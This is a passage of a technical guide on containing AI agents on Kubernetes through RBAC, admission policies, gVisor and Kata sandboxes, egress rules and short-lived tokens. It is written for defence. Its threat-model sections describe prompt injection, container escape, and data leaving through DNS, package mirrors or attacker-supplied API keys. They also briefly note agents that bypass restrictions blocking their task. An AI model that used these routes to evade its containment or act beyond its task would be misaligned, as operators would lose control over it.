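# Just-in-time credentials, sandboxes and kill switches for AI agents on Kubernetes

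## What an AI agent on Kubernetes consists of and what containment means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. Kubernetes is an open-source system that schedules and manages containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across many machines. Operations teams have begun running agents on it to sort alerts, read logs, write diagnostic scripts and restart services. Containment means limiting what an agent can affect, whatever text the model produces. Operators do this with isolated environments, credentials that expire quickly and prepared procedures for emergency shutdown.

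### The agent loop

Octopus Deploy, a vendor of deployment software, likens a language model on its own to a string function, because it takes a prompt and returns a response without changing any file, database or server. A second program, the harness, acts on the model's output. It sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model returns the name of a tool with arguments. The harness runs that tool and adds the result to the model's context (the text the model receives at its next call). The cycle repeats until the model signals that the goal is met or the harness reaches a limit.

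*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) identifies three features of this loop that matter for security. Tool results re-enter the context, so a line in a log file can influence what the agent does next. The agent chooses tools and arguments at run time, so nobody can review its behaviour in advance as they would a script. And many agents keep notes between sessions, so a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, can keep affecting the agent in later sessions.

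The same paper describes a scenario in which an alert reports a rising error rate in a checkout service, the agent summarises the recent logs and proposes a restart, and an on-call engineer approves it. Suppose a simpler version of that agent reads the checkout service's logs, restarts the service when it malfunctions, and writes small scripts that run in a separate sandbox. Suppose also that it can make up to 10 calls a second to APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. A harness that waits for the model before every call will usually stay well below this assumed limit, but a tool that loops through a list can easily reach it.

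### The parts of Kubernetes an agent touches

A Kubernetes cluster consists of a control plane and a set of worker machines called nodes, according to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*. Nodes run pods, the smallest units Kubernetes runs. Each pod is one or more containers placed together on one machine. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a local manager on each node, the kubelet, makes sure that the node's pods and their containers are running. The control plane includes the API server, which handles every read or change of the cluster's recorded state.

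Operators rarely start pods by hand. They record a desired state, such as three copies of the checkout service, and a controller works to make the actual state match. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat. A Deployment is a record that specifies a fixed number of identical pods, and restarting checkout means getting the controllers to replace its pods with new ones. An operator therefore can't stop an agent that runs under a Deployment just by deleting its pod, because a controller creates a replacement, as LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains.

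A namespace is a named partition of the cluster's objects. The checkout service might live in `prod-payments` and the agent in `agents`. Each workload has an identity within its namespace, called a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, a pod with no assigned account gets the namespace's default one, and Kubernetes places credentials for that account inside the pod unless someone has turned this off. The default account has almost no permissions, but if an operator later grants it more for another workload, an agent using that account gets them too.

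Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what an account may do. A Role lists resources and the verbs allowed on them, and a RoleBinding grants the Role to an account. Permissions only add up, according to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*: there are no "deny" rules, so an account holds the sum of everything that any binding gives it. For the checkout agent, a narrow Role in `prod-payments` could look like this:

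```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
```

The rule on logs gives access to the logs of every pod in the namespace, because pods under a Deployment get generated names that nobody can list in advance. The rule on deployments allows much more than restarting one service. A restart is an edit (`patch`) to the template from which the Deployment makes its pods, and RBAC cannot allow that edit without also allowing edits that swap the container image, mount a secret or set the number of copies to zero. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create workloads implicitly gives access to the namespace's secrets and to the powers of any service account in it. Permission to rewrite an existing template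 gives the same access.

So an operator who wants to allow the restart and forbid the rest also needs a check on the content of the request. Kubernetes provides this through admission policies, which the API server applies after RBAC has allowed a request. Podala Narasimha gives an example policy that rejects any request from an agent's identity to delete a workload or scale it to zero.

### Where the model, the harness and the generated code run

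An AI agent usually runs in three places. The model tends to run on a provider's machines, which the harness reaches over the network. The harness may run in the operator's cluster or on a hosted service. Code that the model writes runs wherever the harness sends it, ideally in a sandbox.

An early version of Anthropic's agent service ran the harness and the sandbox in a single container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that this put generated code next to the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions with them. Anthropic's engineers considered narrower tokens but judged that these would rely on a guess about what a model cannot do with a limited token, so they moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the harness similarly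 manages the loop, the model calls, the approvals and the saved state of a run, while the sandbox holds files and executes commands. OpenAI adds that running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes but puts both within one boundary.

Which of these can a cluster operator stop?

Containment mostly does not apply to the model itself. If a provider hosts the model, the operator can withdraw the API key or block the connection. The agent's loop then gets no next step, but a tool call already under way continues. An operator who hosts the model can shut it down, but this also stops every other agent that depends on it.

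An operator can delete the harness pod if the harness runs in the cluster, but not if a provider hosts it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which customers define the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. To stop such an agent, the operator can use whatever stop function the provider offers or remove the access the agent depends on.

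A sandbox in the cluster is easy to stop, but stopping it may not end the agent's run. In Anthropic's design, the harness treats a dead container as a failed tool call and passes the error to the model. If the model retries, a new container can replace the dead one. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the session log and resumes from the last recorded event. Anthropic built these features for reliability, but they also let a run continue after any single part of it stops.

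### The routes by which an agent acts

The Kubernetes API is the route operators think of first, and it is the best guarded, with RBAC, admission policies and an audit log. But an account with the `get` verb on `nodes/proxy` can connect directly to a node's kubelet and run commands in every pod on that node. According to the Kubernetes guidance, this bypasses both admission control and the audit log.

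Cloud providers can accept a Kubernetes service account as proof of identity and exchange it for a cloud role. The agent can then use cloud APIs to create or delete resources under permissions that the cluster's RBAC does not govern.

The guide *Kubernetes RBAC* notes that RBAC does not control traffic between pods, so a compromised pod with no RBAC permissions can still reach every service in the cluster unless network policies prevent it. Even with such policies, one outbound connection has to stay open if a provider hosts the model, and everything in the agent's context goes to that provider by design.

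An agent can also act through other agents by handing them sub-tasks. The receiving agent works with its own identity and permissions, so stopping the sender does not stop the receiver.

Queued work is the least visible route. A Job is a Kubernetes record that asks for a task to run to completion. Once the agent has created one, controllers create the pods, the scheduler assigns them to nodes and the kubelets run them, as the Kubernetes documentation sets out. Nothing in that sequence requires the agent to exist any longer. (The checkout agent's Role above does not permit it to create Jobs, which is one reason to write Roles that narrowly.)

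### Complete mediation

Complete mediation is the long-established security term for making every action pass through a point that checks it. The check has to come before the action. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for coding agents, intercepts system calls (a program's requests to the operating system's kernel) and evaluates them before the kernel executes them, so a denied operation never takes effect. A monitor that reads events afterwards can raise an alarm or kill a process, but a file may already be gone by then.

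Podala Narasimha makes complete mediation a design principle. Every action must go through either a gateway in front of the agent's tools or the API server, which authenticates it, checks its arguments and logs it. In his reference architecture, the agent's pod can open connections only to the cluster's name service, the gateway and the model. In an emergency, revoking the agent's identity would then be enough to stop it, even if its pod keeps running, provided that the agent really has no other way to act.

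*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) objects that tool-level controls cover only the actions an agent declares. They do not cover a script that the agent writes and runs, so complete mediation becomes an assumption about how the system is deployed. *Kairos* moves the check to the edge of a small virtual machine that encloses the whole agent. There, tool calls, shell commands and generated scripts all appear as operations on files or on the network, so the monitor does not need to distinguish between them.

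This narrows the assumption but doesn't remove it, because Hempel and colleagues still assume that the channels they watch are the only channels to the outside. They treat the connection to the model provider as internal, and leave covert channels and escapes from the virtual machine out of scope. They also separate confinement, which ensures that every effect passes the monitor, from authorisation, which determines what the monitor lets through. An agent that follows an injected instruction while staying within its permissions defeats authorisation but not confinement.

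### What to assume about the agent

Podala Narasimha's threat model assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later choice of tool and argument ("we grant the attacker the agent"). The attacker may plant text in a log or ticket, run or take over a tool server, influence the code the agent writes, or be a low-privilege user who uses the agent's greater privileges. The design trusts the control plane, the node's kernel, the container runtime, the gateway, the policy engines and the identity provider. It does not trust the model, the agent's process, anything in the agent's context or any code it generates.

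With such a harsh premise, nobody has to estimate how often a given model resists a given attack, a figure that would change with every new model and attacker. However, the resulting restrictions also hinder useful work. Blocking outbound traffic by default breaks tools that fetch documentation, and approvals slow down repairs.

The list includes benign failure as a separate case, in which a model error, a hallucination or a feedback loop causes harm without an adversary. Suppose checkout keeps failing because a database behind it is down. The agent restarts checkout, sees errors, restarts it again, and makes the outage worse. Each of these calls is authorised. Podala Narasimha considers such runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker, but gives no incident counts to support this. An operator mainly has to stop a runaway loop and repair the service, but after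 an attack must also investigate what the agent copied, changed or left behind.

An agent that bypasses a restriction because it blocks the task does not fit well into the category of attack or of error. Nobody attacked it, and it is competently doing something it should not do. Hempel and colleagues point to recent incidents in which agents compromised infrastructure far outside their task. A design that can contain a fully compromised agent should also contain this one, because the design does not depend on the cause of the behaviour.

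*Containing the Autonomous Operator* is a design study by one independent researcher. It reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, and no red-team exercise against its policies. Its table of threats and controls records the researcher's own assessment. It proposes experiments for later work, such as disabling one layer to see whether the layer below still prevents the harm. The study is useful because it spells out its assumptions, but it cannot show whether the controls work.

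### What each control is for

The sandbox limits what the code inside it can access. A script written by the checkout agent should not be able to read node files, obtain the harness's tokens or connect to the payments database. The sandbox does not stop the harness itself from ordering a restart through the API server.

Credentials limit what an agent is authorised to do. With the Role above, the agent can change only the `checkout` deployment, and only until its token expires. Within those limits, it can still restart the deployment repeatedly for no good reason.

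The kill switch limits how long an agent can run. It lets somebody stop a run that the sandbox and the Role both allowed, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done. If an agent makes 10 calls a second and an operator needs five minutes to notice the problem and act on it, the agent can make up to 3,000 calls in that time.

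## Sandboxes: separating the agent from the node and the network

When the checkout agent writes a diagnostic script, the harness usually runs it in an ordinary container, the default on Kubernetes. A container is a group of Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. The kernel, the part of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices, gives these processes their own file tree, process list and network interfaces. But all the ordinary containers on a node share one kernel, so a script that exploits a kernel flaw can escape its container and reach the node, where other pods are running.

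NVIDIA engineer Zvonko Kaiser said in a panel discussion, "If it's shared, it's vulnerable" (reported by the online magazine Superuser, April 2026). An attacker who reaches the node can list the other workloads and work towards the control plane. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a vulnerability in runc, a program that many systems use to start containers, which let a crafted container reach the host's files until the maintainers patched it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models can reliably break out of weakly configured containers.

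Checks on tool calls don't cover what a script does once it is running, so they don't make up for a weak container. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that the operating system enforce the limits and that the sandbox have its own kernel.

### A system call in an ordinary container, in gVisor and in Kata

Suppose the script opens the file `/workspace/errors.txt`. A program cannot read a disk by itself, so it makes a system call and waits for a kernel to do the work.

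In an ordinary container, the script's request to open a file goes straight to the node's kernel. The kernel applies any system-call filter the operator has set, finds the path in the container's file tree, checks the permissions and returns a file handle. The script has now passed input of its choice to the code that runs the whole node. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a flaw in any call the filter permits may let the script escape the container.

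gVisor is an open-source kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It catches the script's call before the node's kernel carries it out, and handles the call itself with its own list of open files and its own checks. Sometimes gVisor needs something that only the node can supply, such as the contents of the file. It then makes a system call to the node's kernel on its own behalf, from a much smaller set than a normal program can use. An attacker who wants to reach the node has to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw within that smaller set.

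Kata Containers runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. When a script in the pod makes a system call to read a file, the guest kernel handles it. If the file is on storage that the node shares with the virtual machine, the guest kernel requests the data through a virtual device, and a process on the node fetches it. To reach the node, an attacker has to defeat the guest kernel and then the software that runs the virtual machine.

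These extra steps slow some scripts more than others. gVisor adds work to each system call, so a script that does arithmetic in memory hardly slows down, while one that unpacks thousands of small files may slow down a lot. Kata handles most calls inside the virtual machine at close to normal speed, but every pod has to start its own kernel and keep it in memory.

Few measurements of this are available. Podala Narasimha notes that gVisor adds overhead to workloads with many system calls but does not quantify it. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on execution security for coding agents and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. An operator choosing a runtime can time the same hundred diagnostic scripts under each one, which would also reveal any scripts that don't work.

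Scripts can fail under gVisor because it reimplements Linux and lacks some features that programs depend on. Kata runs most programs because it uses a real Linux kernel, but it needs nodes that support hardware virtualisation. Many cloud nodes are themselves virtual machines and don't support it.

Separate kernels also make it harder to monitor a script from the node. Podala Narasimha proposes a rule for Tetragon, a tool that monitors the node's kernel. The rule kills any sandbox process that opens a file in the directories where tokens are normally found, and he counts it among the layers that would stop a malicious script in a gVisor or Kata sandbox. Under Kata, however, the guest kernel opens the file, so a monitor on the node doesn't detect the script doing it. gVisor's kernel obstructs the monitor in a similar way. The rule is therefore better suited to ordinary containers.

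If monitoring runs inside the sandbox, Kaiser said on the panel, whoever reads the logs has to trust the agent to report its own behaviour truthfully. Janet Kuo, a Kubernetes maintainer at Google, replied that the logging should run entirely outside the sandbox.

The panellists differed on which agents need their own kernel. Kuo thought an agent that only summarises text may be fine in a standard container, while one that runs generated code or shell commands needs strict isolation. Kaiser would sandbox every workload that an operator doesn't trust completely, because even a summariser can read a prompt injection or load a compromised library. The panel was enthusiastic about virtual machines, as might be expected from a group that included Kata's founder and two NVIDIA employees who work on such products. Under either position, the checkout agent needs a sandbox because it runs scripts it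 has just written.

Kaiser pointed out that with Kata, whoever runs the infrastructure can still read the virtual machine's memory. Anyone who worries about this needs confidential containers, which build on Kata and encrypt the memory while the workload runs.

### The Agent Sandbox resources

An agent's sandbox differs from the interchangeable pods of a Deployment because it is a single instance that may need to keep its files and sits idle for long periods. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project that Google launched within the Kubernetes community in November 2025, adds a resource type for this kind of workload. According to the project's *Overview*, it manages the pods and leaves isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata.

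It defines four kinds of record:

- A `Sandbox` describes a single pod with a stable name and, if needed, storage that outlives the pod.
- A `SandboxTemplate` holds settings that many sandboxes share, including their network rules.
- A `SandboxWarmPool` keeps a number of sandboxes from one template running and ready.
- A `SandboxClaim` requests a sandbox from a pool.

When the harness has a script to run, it creates a claim that names a pool. To save start-up time, the controller assigns it a sandbox that is already running, and the pool starts a replacement. According to the Kubernetes project's blog, starting a new pod adds about a second, though the blog doesn't break this figure down by runtime. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* argues that each tool call needs its own isolated sandbox. If each one needed a new pod, an agent that made 50 tool calls would wait about 50 seconds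 in total.

*Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that Google's managed version can hand out 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. At that latency, 45 of the 50 calls would wait at most nine seconds in total. These are Google's figures for its own product, and the post does not describe the test. They cover handing over sandboxes that have already started, so they don't show how quickly gVisor starts.

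Podala Narasimha recommends one sandbox per session instead of one per call. This saves time, but a malicious script can leave files behind for the next script in the same session. He warns against reusing a sandbox across users, because one user's session could contaminate another's.

Warm pools complicate security fixes. Suppose an operator adds a missing memory limit to the template. By default, according to Agent Sandbox, the pool replaces each existing sandbox only after somebody claims or deletes it, so the next few claims still get sandboxes without the limit. If the operator sets the pool's update strategy to `Recreate`, the controller deletes the outdated sandboxes straight away, but it never replaces one that an agent has already claimed. By contrast, a change to the template's network rules also reaches sandboxes that are already running, because all sandboxes from a template share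 one network policy.

#### Suspension and scheduled shutdown

An operator suspends a sandbox by setting its `operatingMode` to `Suspended`. The controller then ends the pod but keeps the `Sandbox` record and its storage volumes. When the sandbox resumes, the controller creates a new pod and attaches the same volumes. Running processes and memory contents are lost unless the platform can save them too. Royal and Hockin describe snapshots on Google's service that do this and let an idle agent resume in seconds.

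Hema Bontha of NVIDIA argued on the Superuser panel that an agent in Kata leaves nothing behind in memory once someone kills it. But if a script has planted a harmful file on a persistent volume, the file will still be there when a suspended sandbox resumes. Suspending the sandbox after an attack therefore preserves evidence but is a poor way to clean up.

An operator can schedule a sandbox's shutdown by setting `shutdownTime` to an exact date and time. At that time, the controller removes the pod and its network service. By default, `shutdownPolicy` is set to `Retain`, which keeps the `Sandbox` record and any persistent volumes. Setting it to `Delete` removes them too. A sandbox without a `shutdownTime` runs until somebody deletes it. Anyone with permission to edit `Sandbox` records can postpone the shutdown, so the agent's Role should not include that permission.

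While the mode is `Running`, the controller replaces a deleted pod, much as a Deployment does, so deleting the pod alone does not stop the sandbox. By default, the controller leaves a failed pod in place. With `failedPodPolicy: Recreate`, it starts a new one, waiting 5 seconds at first and doubling the wait up to 5 minutes if the failures continue.

#### Versions

The project has changed quickly enough to break example code that is only months old. *Agent Sandbox updates* (Kuo, 2026) announced releases up to 0.4.3 on 1 May. The current installation instructions use version 1.0.2 and the API version `agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1`. Release 1.0.0 removed the older `v1alpha1`, according to Agent Sandbox's *v1alpha1 to v1beta1 Migration Guide*. Podala Narasimha's example from October 2026 still uses `v1alpha1`, so a cluster with the current release will reject it, though he tells readers to check the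 versions.

According to the release notes for Agent Sandbox's 0.5.0 release candidate, `operatingMode` replaces the older `replicas` field, and claims now name a warm pool instead of a template. The notes also list several security fixes in the project's own code. One stops users from overriding reserved system labels, which could have let them redirect traffic meant for another sandbox. The controller is part of what an operator has to trust, so it needs patches too.

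Google is also developing Agent Substrate, a project for much larger numbers of agents. Royal and Hockin describe a minimal control plane that bypasses some of Kubernetes' limitations. If sandboxes there start without going through the API server, Kubernetes' admission policies won't check them, and operators will need an equivalent check in the new system.

### A hardened specification

An operator can create a `Sandbox` that has very little isolation. The shortest example in Agent Sandbox's *Overview* specifies only a name and a container image, which on most clusters produces an ordinary container on the shared kernel. That container probably also has a Kubernetes token, because Agent Sandbox turns off token mounting by default only for sandboxes created from a template. Its automatic network policy also applies only to those sandboxes.

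The specification below adapts Podala Narasimha's hardened example to the current API version and adds a shutdown time.

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: checkout-script
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  shutdownTime: "2026-10-07T15:30:00Z"
  shutdownPolicy: Delete
  podTemplate:
    metadata:
      labels:
        app.kubernetes.io/component: agent-sandbox
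    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      containers:
      - name: script
        securityContext:
          runAsNonRoot: true
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          capabilities:
            drop: ["ALL"]
          seccompProfile:
            type: RuntimeDefault
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
        image: registry.example/diagnostics@sha256:<digest>
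        resources:
          limits:
            memory: 1Gi
            cpu: "1"
            ephemeral-storage: 512Mi
        volumeMounts:
        - mountPath: /workspace
          name: workspace
      volumes:
      - name: workspace
        emptyDir:
          sizeLimit: 512Mi
```

Other policies can find the pod by its `labels`. The label has to be under `podTemplate`, because the controller copies labels to the pod from there, according to the Agent Sandbox documentation. Podala Narasimha's example puts it on the `Sandbox` record itself. If the controller doesn't copy it from there, a network policy that selects pods by this label will match nothing and produce no error message.

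`runtimeClassName: gvisor` selects the runtime by naming a RuntimeClass, a record that tells nodes how to start a pod. The name varies between clusters. A misspelt name is easy to notice because the pod won't run. A missing line is worse, because the pod runs normally in the cluster's default runtime. The Agent Sandbox documentation describes an admission policy that rejects any `Sandbox` without this line. Someone who creates the `Sandbox` directly sees the error at once, but if the `Sandbox` is created from a claim, the error appears only in the controller's logs.

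Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the Kubernetes token out of the pod, but a cloud provider's identity system can still add its own token if the pod's service account has a cloud role. The sandbox's service account should therefore have no cloud role and no RBAC permissions.

`runAsNonRoot: true` makes the kubelet refuse to start a container whose process would run as root, the Linux user with full privileges. `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` prevents a process from gaining more privileges than the process that started it. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading kernel modules, and containers usually start with a few of them. A diagnostic script needs none, so its container can drop them all with `drop: ["ALL"]`.

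`seccompProfile` applies the runtime's standard filter on system calls. It is most useful in an ordinary container, where the script's calls go straight to the node's kernel.

The long digest after `image` identifies the exact contents of the image. With a tag such as `latest`, someone who can write to the registry could change what the sandbox runs without changing the specification.

`readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` stops the script from altering the programs installed in the container. The script can still write to `/workspace`, which here is temporary storage that is deleted with the pod. Restricting writes also matters because, according to NVIDIA, configuration files in a workspace may contain commands that an agent's tools later run outside the sandbox. If a harness reads files back from `/workspace`, it should treat them as data and never load its own settings from there.

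The resource limits protect the node's other pods. The kernel slows a script that tries to use more than one processor core and kills a process that takes the container over 1 GiB of memory. If the pod uses more than 512 MiB of temporary storage, the kubelet evicts it. The limits don't cap the number of requests a script sends to other systems.

An operator can enforce much of this for a whole namespace with Kubernetes's restricted Pod Security Standard, which Podala Narasimha applies to every namespace that hosts agents or sandboxes. The standard forbids privileged pods, folders mounted from the node and the use of the node's own network. Network policies generally do not apply to pods on the node's network, so this last rule also supports the controls on outgoing traffic. Because the standard does not require a separate kernel, the admission policy on `runtimeClassName` is still necessary.

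### Egress: closing the network by default

The specification above does not restrict egress, the traffic that leaves a pod. A Kubernetes pod can normally connect to any address it can route to. Once a NetworkPolicy covers the pod's egress, only traffic that matches one of its rules may leave. Podala Narasimha starts with a policy that blocks all traffic in and out, and his sandboxes typically get no outside connection.

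Agent Sandbox's automatic policy is more permissive than this. According to its reference, a template without a `networkPolicy` section gets a "Secure Default" that blocks private addresses but lets the sandbox connect to the public internet. This protects the cluster but doesn't stop a script from sending customer data to an outside server. Royal and Hockin mention default-deny network policy among the product's features, but the open-source version by default applies it only to incoming traffic. To block all outgoing traffic as well, the operator has to add a `networkPolicy` section with an empty `egress` list.

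Kubernetes stores network policies but relies on the cluster's network plugin to enforce them. Agent Sandbox's guide for Azure warns that clusters without a policy engine silently ignore the NetworkPolicy. `kubectl` still lists the policy, but it blocks no traffic. The only convincing test is to try a forbidden connection from inside a sandbox and see it fail.

Cloud machines can query a metadata service at a fixed address on the node, and this service may return credentials for the node's own cloud role. A script that reaches it could get cloud permissions even though its pod has no token. Agent Sandbox's default policy blocks the metadata service, but an operator who replaces that policy with custom rules has to keep the block. A rule for IPv4 leaves IPv6 open, so the 0.5.0 release candidate added a block on local IPv6 addresses.

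### Allowing a service by name

Standard NetworkPolicies identify outside destinations by IP address, while the model's provider publishes a host name, such as `bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com` for Amazon's model service in one region. The addresses behind that name change. If an operator allows only the current address, the agent loses access to its model when the provider switches to another. The operator could allow the provider's whole address range, but thousands of other customers may run servers in that range, including an attacker who wants to receive stolen data.

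Some network plugins accept host names instead. Cilium, an open-source plugin, monitors the pod's DNS lookups, which translate names into addresses. When the pod looks up an allowed name, Cilium permits connections to the addresses in the reply, so the rule keeps working when the service's address changes. However, Cilium still checks connections by address, so allowing one service also allows any other service at the same address.

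DNS lookups can also leak data. A script can put data into the name it looks up, and the cluster's name service may pass the query on to whoever runs that domain, even if the firewall later blocks the connection. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated resolvers, the servers that answer DNS queries, but this helps only if the resolvers also reject names the agent doesn't need. Podala Narasimha's Cilium example permits DNS queries for every name, so it doesn't prevent this leak. An operator could narrow the pattern to the model's host name and the cluster's internal names. Docker's sandbox product, which is separate from Kubernetes, does something similar by applying the same network policy to its internal resolver as to its other controls.

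An outbound proxy gives finer control. The pod may connect only to the proxy, which allows or refuses each connection based on the name of the destination. If the proxy also decrypts the traffic, it can check individual requests and, for example, permit downloads but refuse uploads. Docker sends all outgoing TCP traffic (the kind that web requests normally use) through a proxy on the host that refuses everything without a matching rule. On Kubernetes, a network policy has to block every route around the proxy, because a script can ignore a proxy address set in the container's environment.

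If a task needs a destination that isn't on the list, both NVIDIA and Podala Narasimha would have a person approve the connection. NVIDIA wants each connection approved separately, with no approval carrying over to later ones. But it warns that people who see many requests start to approve them without reading them. The list should be complete enough that requests are rare.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

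The three largest cloud providers each offer a managed Kubernetes service: Amazon's EKS, Microsoft's AKS and Google's GKE. Podala Narasimha compares them using the providers' documentation as of late 2026.

| | EKS | AKS | GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime with a separate kernel | None managed; the operator installs gVisor or Kata | Kata, on Azure Linux nodes | gVisor |
| Agent Sandbox | Open-source version | Open-source version | Managed add-on with warm pools |
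| Egress rules by host name | Not in Amazon's own plugin; needs Cilium or a proxy | Paid add-on, with Cilium | Available with Google's Dataplane V2 |
| Private connection to the provider's models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GKE requires the least setup. On EKS, the operator has to install the runtime on dedicated nodes and patch it, so a small team may end up running an outdated gVisor on an up-to-date kernel. AKS falls between the two. *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads* (Kaiser, 2025) described Agent Sandbox's Kata support as functional but thinly documented at launch. The project has since published a guide for running it on AKS.

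The host-name rules have limits that matter at scale. Microsoft warns that its version may slow down above about 1,000 requests per second per pod, which is a hundred times the 10 calls per second assumed for the checkout agent. Google's version handles at most 50 addresses per host name. Providers change these features often. The EKS entry is the one to check first, because a managed option there would save an operator the most work.

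A private connection lets the agent reach the model at an address inside the operator's network. The operator can then put that address on the allowlist instead of public ones, which change. Google also offers VPC Service Controls, a perimeter around its APIs that restricts where data can go even when the caller has valid credentials.

### Why allowed destinations remain outlets

A host-name rule identifies a service but not an account, because many customers share the same model endpoint and host name. If an attacker gives the agent a key for the attacker's own account, a request carrying stolen data goes to a permitted destination, so the network policy allows it. Google's perimeter addresses this problem. A proxy can too, if it accepts only requests that use the operator's own account.

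A script can send data out of the sandbox through a package mirror, a server that stores copies of software libraries, because each download request contains text that the script chose. If the mirror doesn't have the package, it may pass the request to a public registry. Some mirrors also accept uploads, which other people can then download. An operator can reduce these risks with a read-only mirror that serves a fixed set of packages, or put the libraries in the container image and remove the connection to the mirror.

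It helps to give the harness the connections that the sandbox doesn't need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, does this in Hawk, its evaluation platform. A trusted runner makes all the model calls and has open egress, partly because it needs to install packages. The agent's commands run in a separate sandbox that has no model key and cannot connect to the outside by default, so a script there has no direct route to the model provider.

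A sandboxed script can still send data out of the cluster indirectly, because its output enters the model's context. If the checkout agent's script prints a customer's card number from a log file, the number leaves through the harness, even though the sandbox has no egress. A network policy cannot prevent this without cutting off the model. The operator has to keep the card number out of the log, or remove it before the script or the model can read it. Podala Narasimha puts the filter that removes such data in the tools that return the logs.

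## Short-lived and just-in-time credentials: how they are issued and how they expire

The sandbox for the checkout agent's scripts holds no Kubernetes token, but the harness needs one to read logs and restart the service. An attacker who copies this token can use it from any machine that can reach the API server. An expiry time limits the damage from a copied token, but it does little against an attacker who controls the harness, because the harness keeps receiving new tokens. To limit that damage, the operator has to control when the agent has each permission.

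### How a pod gets its token

Kubernetes used to keep a permanent token for every service account in a Secret, a record for sensitive values. Its design document for today's tokens, *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), notes that a stolen token worked for as long as the account existed, and that any service that received a token could use it to pose as the sender elsewhere. Kubernetes' *Reduction of Secret-based Service Account Tokens* (2021) describes how clusters stopped creating permanent tokens automatically and began to remove unused ones. An operator can still create a permanent token by hand, so it is worth checking that no agent's account has one.

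With the default settings, a token now reaches the harness as follows:

1. When somebody creates the pod, the API server adds a volume for the token to the pod's specification.
2. The scheduler assigns the pod to a node, and the node's kubelet sends the API server a TokenRequest. This names the service account, the pod, the intended recipient (called the audience) and the desired lifetime.
3. The API server checks that the pod belongs to that kubelet's node, signs a token and returns it with an expiry time.
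4. The kubelet writes the token to a file inside the pod.
5. The harness reads the file and attaches the token to its requests.

A kubelet can request tokens only for pods on its own node, so an attacker who takes over one node cannot use token requests to obtain the identities of pods on other nodes.

An operator can also define a token for a service other than the API server. This part of a pod specification requests one for a tool gateway:

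```yaml
volumes:
- name: gateway-token
  projected:
    sources:
    - serviceAccountToken:
        path: token
        audience: tool-gateway
        expirationSeconds: 600
```

According to Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes*, a token's `expirationSeconds` defaults to one hour and must be at least ten minutes. An administrator can set a maximum for the cluster. The API server may grant a different lifetime from the one requested, so the requesting program should rely on the expiry time in the reply.

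The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed text whose contents anyone can read but nobody can alter without breaking the signature. For the volume above, the main contents might be:

```json
{
  "aud": ["tool-gateway"],
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791375000,
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:agents:checkout-agent",
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "agents",
    "pod": {
      "name": "checkout-agent-0",
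      "uid": "5e0bd49b-f040-43b0-99b7-22765a53f7f3"
    }
  }
}
```

`aud` is the audience, the service the token is meant for. Any other service should reject it. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, here ten minutes apart. `sub` is the service account. The pod's `uid` distinguishes it from any later pod with the same name, such as the one created when a suspended sandbox resumes. The API server looks up permissions at each request rather than reading them from the token, so if an operator removes a permission from the agent's Role, the agent's existing tokens lose it too.

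### Renewal and the one-year extension

The kubelet requests a new token once the old one is past 80% of its lifetime or more than 24 hours old. It replaces a one-hour token after 48 minutes and a ten-minute token after eight. The harness has to read the file again to get the new token. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* suggests that reloading it on a schedule, for example every five minutes, is often good enough. A five-minute schedule is too slow for ten-minute tokens. If the harness reads the file just before the kubelet replaces the token at eight minutes, it doesn't read it again until almost 13 minutes. The old token expires at ten minutes, so requests fail for nearly three minutes.

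Many older programs read the token only once. To avoid breaking them, Kubernetes' developers added an extension that gives automatically mounted tokens a real lifetime of up to one year. The automatic mount requests a lifetime of 3,607 seconds, a value that people are unlikely to choose themselves. When the API server receives a request for this lifetime, it issues a token that lasts a year but reports an expiry after 3,607 seconds, so the kubelet still renews it about every 48 minutes. In a sample token in the Kubernetes documentation, `exp` is exactly 365 days after `iat`, and a separate field, `warnafter`, records the 3,607 seconds.

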